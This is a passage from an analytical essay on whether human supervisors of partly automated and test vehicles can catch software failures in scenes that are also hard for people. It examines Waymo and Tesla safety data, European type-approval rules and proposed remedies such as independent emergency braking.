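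The reports also had no standard measure of how hard the scene was, how close the car came to a collision or how long the driver took to respond. Companies could use different thresholds for what to report. The reports did not cover owners' cars with partial automation, which do far more supervised driving than test fleets.

Whether a takeover was necessary depends on what the car would have done without the driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven by Waymo's test fleet in Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator in the car. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had left the software in control. The study counted 18 collisions or minor contacts on the road and 29 more that happened only in simulation.

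Dividing 18 by the total of 47 gives a miss rate of 38%, but this is not the conditional miss rate, because the software had often done nothing wrong. Nearly all of the 47 events involved a mistake by another road user, such as a driver running into the back of the Waymo, and an operator can do little about a car approaching from behind. Waymo also ran the simulations itself and had to assume how other people would have reacted.

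The right method is still for a company to remove the collisions that neither the software nor the operator could have prevented, then sort the remaining catches and misses by lighting, visibility and type of hazard. Recordings of the driver's eyes would show which misses happened while the driver was watching the road. A test fleet with only 47 events in 6.1 million miles would leave most of these categories nearly empty. Customers' cars together cover enough distance to fill them, and many already have a camera pointed at the driver.

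## Safety arguments that rely on the human to catch rare cases

Companies and regulators don't know the conditional miss rate when they have to decide whether supervised cars are safe enough. In their published arguments, they give evidence that crashes are rare and that supervisors pay attention, but much less evidence that an attentive supervisor can catch the software's particular failures.

Supervision is still worth having, and shared difficulty alone can't make a supervised car less safe than the same person driving it manually. But the most common safeguards address inattention, and they do little to help when neither the software nor the supervisor can see a pedestrian.

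### What companies and regulators claim

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and also tells drivers to stay attentive. The figure comes from Tesla's November 2025 safety report. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argues that none of the report's headline claims withstand scrutiny, and notes that its US average reflects cars more than 12 years old.

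The evidence Tesla assembled in 2026 for European approval makes a fairer comparison. Its *Article 39* dashboard compares cars using the system in North America with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and similar features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system on, depending on the type of road. Tesla argues there that safety is "not contingent on flawless performance", partly because the driver can take over.

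These figures measure the software and supervisor together, so they don't show how many of the software's failures supervisors catch. Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for lighting, weather, traffic or scene complexity. If owners switch the system off when the sun is low, some of the hardest driving will be counted as manual driving.

Tesla's own test drivers supervised the software for 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and Tesla reports no collisions caused by the software's performance. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as about one per 265,000 miles (the upper 95% limit). On fixed routes in six cities, the software passed 99.7% of its crosswalk tests. To judge the supervision, one would want to know what the failed tests had in common and whether the test driver noticed the problem in time.

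In Europe, partial automation normally has to meet UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which requires an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. The regulation defines "controllability" as the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. For a software failure, this is close to one minus the conditional miss rate. But where software can't follow every country's traffic rules, the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate", according to the regulation's introduction, so this compensation is assumed rather than measured. A "safety-critical occurrence" must also involve a collision that injures someone or sets off a device such as an airbag, so the definition excludes failures that the supervisor caught.

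The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, with exemptions from parts of that regulation. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. The tests included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW concluded that the system is "at least as safe" as other driver assistance because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. When it approved the system, RDW had called it safer than the others, for the same reason. Monitoring works well against inattention, but it doesn't show that an attentive driver will see what the cameras miss.

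The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked RDW to publish its evidence that Tesla Assisted Driving, as Tesla now calls the system in Europe, improves safety beyond what mandatory emergency braking already achieves. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December. The Finnish agency Traficom (2026) has asked whether the system is safe "particularly in Finnish conditions".

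After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before they test prototypes. It also urged NHTSA to check that companies monitor operators adequately. A plan for crash risk could cover scenes that are hard for an attentive operator, but the NTSB did not mention such scenes in its recommendation.

### A failure profile that a person can supervise

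In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) say that a company testing on public roads should show that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and will handle the failure correctly. The company should also show that a person can supervise the software's failure profile, meaning the kinds of failures it has and how often they occur.

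The rate of unsafe events depends on the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor does not correct. Koopman and Osyk argue that improving the first number can worsen the second, because people pay less attention to a car that rarely fails. They divide this relationship into five regions:

| How often the software fails | What happens to supervision |
|---|---|
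| Every few seconds | The supervisor should stop the test, since the car isn't ready for public roads |
| Fairly often | The supervisor stays alert but may tire or respond badly |
| Infrequently | The supervisor loses focus while failures are still common enough to be dangerous |
| Very infrequently, with most failures detected by the software | A less attentive supervisor may cope if the warning comes early enough |
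| Almost never | Nobody can easily tell how well the supervisor would respond |

They call the middle region the "valley of degraded supervision". Their curves are hypothetical, but the idea fits an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which supervisors missed the single failure of an otherwise perfect car. The practical advice is for companies to tighten supervision as their software goes from failing fairly often to failing infrequently, when they may be most tempted to relax it.

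Koopman and Osyk's curves show supervision changing only with the frequency of failure. Shared difficulty means that the profile must also describe the scenes. Take two invented test fleets, each of whose software fails 100 times per million miles:

| Scene | Supervisors miss | Failures, fleet A | Failures, fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd vehicle in daylight | 1% | 90 | 40 |
| Pedestrian in black on an unlit road | 30% | 10 | 60 |
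| Double failures | | 3.9 | 18.4 |

Fleet B has nearly five times as many double failures, although its software fails no more often. If its developers fixed all 40 daylight failures, the software would fail 40% less often, but double failures would fall only from 18.4 to 18. If having fewer failures to catch also made supervisors slightly less attentive, so that they missed 31% of the pedestrians in the dark instead of 30%, double failures would rise to 18.6, making the fleet slightly more dangerous than it was before the fix.

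A large mileage total doesn't show that the same hard scenarios can cause both the automated vehicle and its human supervisor to fail. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that statistical arguments from road testing depend on failures being random and independent, and that some failures are neither.

### The case for supervision

In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton compares test cars to teenage learner drivers. Learners drive on public roads with an adult beside them, even though nobody expects the adult to be perfect. The useful question is how much risk the arrangement adds.

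The earlier formula supports this defence. A person driving alone misses a hazard in scene x with probability h(x). A supervised car misses it only if the software and the supervisor both do, which has probability m(x)hF(x), where hF(x) is the supervisor's miss rate after the software has failed. If the software's silence has no effect on the supervisor, hF(x) equals h(x), and the supervised car can't miss more hazards than the person alone, however much the scenes that are hard for the software overlap with those that are hard for the person. Even if silence raises the supervisor's miss rate on hard hazards from 50% to 70%, the supervised car misses only 14% of them if the software misses 20%.

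This defence works less well for immature software. A prototype that missed 80% of hard hazards and the same supervisor would miss 56% of them together, which is worse than the person alone. The comparison also leaves out hazards that the software creates, for example by running a red light, and any loss of attention during supervised driving. Still, it shows that shared difficulty mainly undermines exaggerated estimates of the protection a supervisor adds. It isn't by itself a reason to prefer manual driving.

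People can also use context to anticipate a hidden hazard, but a pedestrian in black beyond the reach of the headlights may give no clue. Slowing down is more widely useful, because a driver can do it before working out what an object is. Supervisors in Lee and colleagues' simulator seldom took such precautions, though. Companies could train test operators to slow down whenever the view is poor, but getting millions of car owners to do so would be harder.

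The best reply to the objection is that people find many of the machine's hard cases easy, such as pedestrians wearing reflective strips, for whom some cars don't brake. This advantage may shrink as the software improves, because supervised testing tends to remove the failures that people catch and leave the rest. Developers can find the caught failures in the records and fix them. If the supervisor also misses a failure and there is no collision, perhaps because the pedestrian steps back, nobody may ever know about it.

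### Which remedies address shared difficulty

The table gives a judgement of how much each measure would help with each route to a double failure.

| Measure | Shared difficulty | Inattention | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent braking with different sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower speed in poor visibility | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| No automation in poor visibility | Yes, but the person then drives alone | Yes | Yes |
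| Warning based on predicted difficulty | Only if early and trained on the right failures | Yes | Yes |
| Display of what the car has detected | Only if the car has detected something | Little | Yes |
| Second operator | Little | Yes | Somewhat |
| Attention monitoring | No | Yes | Little |

Independent emergency braking is the most promising option because it doesn't need the supervisor to notice anything. Volvo's simulation suggests that its system would probably have saved Herzberg. The braking system needs different sensors from the main system, since a second set of cameras could easily miss the same pedestrian in a dark coat. It also has to act without waiting for the main software to identify the object. It would still do little for a child completely hidden by a van, and it could brake unnecessarily.

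Banning automation on dark or foggy roads prevents double failures there, but leaves the person without the software's help. The ban is a sensible precaution for a prototype whose performance at night is unknown, but it could cause more crashes than it prevents for a mature car that detects most pedestrians in the dark. A lower speed limit keeps the software's help and gives both the software and the supervisor more time to react.

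A supervisor could use the failure predictor built by Hecker and colleagues to know when to be careful. Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three parts, training the driving model on the first, training the predictor on that model's errors in the second, and testing both on the third. The predictor forecast failures up to 2 seconds ahead. When people took over the 25% of driving that it rated most hazardous, safety improved by 19% to 154% compared with the same amount of manual driving at regular intervals. The gain was larger when only bigger errors counted as failures.

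Two seconds is less than the average supervisor needed in Merat and Jamson's experiment. A deeper problem is that failure is defined as a departure from what the human driver did. If the driver missed a pedestrian in the dark and carried on at the same speed, a model that did the same would be scored as correct. The predictor would then be trained to treat the scene as safe. It could miss the scenes in which people and software fail together, unless developers trained it on hazards identified afterwards or by lidar. Tesla's system gives a simpler warning when it detects poor visibility, but NHTSA found crashes in which that warning came too late or not at all.

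Displays seemed to help supervisors in Wang and colleagues' simulator. A display could point the supervisor to something that the lidar has detected but the software can't identify. If the car has detected nothing, though, the display shows an empty road even when a pedestrian is there. A supervisor who can see the pedestrian would know to brake, but an empty display might reassure one who sees only a vague shape, as the absence of marks seems to have reassured some mammogram readers.

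A second operator can take over from one who is looking at a phone, but has much the same eyesight. Suppose that both operators miss 90% of the same half of the hard hazards and 10% of the other half, so each misses 50% overall. The pair would miss 41% of these hazards, compared with 25% if their errors were independent, which is Eckhardt and Lee's result applied to people.

Attention monitoring does not address scenarios that are hard for both the vehicle and its supervisor, and it does not always prevent inattention. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. UNECE acknowledges that such systems look for physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly detect whether the driver is mentally engaged.

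A monitor could also check whether the supervisor has looked at each hazard. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried this with seven people on 25 laps of a route in Sydney. They compared the direction of each person's head with the positions of vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected. Because this method only counts what the car detects, a supervisor could get a perfect score without ever looking at a pedestrian whom the car had missed and was about to hit.

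### A test of the conditional miss rate

A company could measure the conditional miss rate directly, using failures that its software has actually made.

The company would need to collect those failures without relying on supervisors to report them, because a sample of takeovers contains only failures that somebody caught. Reviewers could instead work backwards through recordings, since a pedestrian whom the software missed at 60 metres is often unmistakable at 10. Cars with extra lidar could detect people at the roadside whom the cameras and the supervisor missed entirely. The company would then draw a random sample of the failures, including those in which luck prevented a crash.

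The comparison group would be hazards that the software handled correctly. Researchers should match the two groups on speed and how long the participant has been driving, but not on lighting, contrast or how suddenly the hazard appears, because matching on those would remove the difficulty they want to measure. A separate comparison, between hazards in dark scenes that the software missed and those it handled, could show whether the hazards that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for people even when all the scenes are dark.

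Video replay in a simulator might be enough for daylight scenes, but researchers should restage the darkest ones on a closed road with dummies. Each participant would meet one hazard after a long, uneventful trip, either driving manually or supervising a car that does not respond to the hazard. A miss would mean failing to brake or steer in time to avoid the hazard. A camera would record whether the participant was watching the road, so researchers could report attentive and inattentive misses separately.

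If attentive supervisors miss 1% of the hazards that the software handles and 10% of those it misses, a little over 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 in each. Measuring darkness, glare and hidden pedestrians separately would multiply the number of people needed, so a company might start with the scenes that cause most of its software's failures.

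Regulators could require such a test as part of the failure profile. RDW already requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It could also ask for a random sample of the software's failures and restage them on its own test track.
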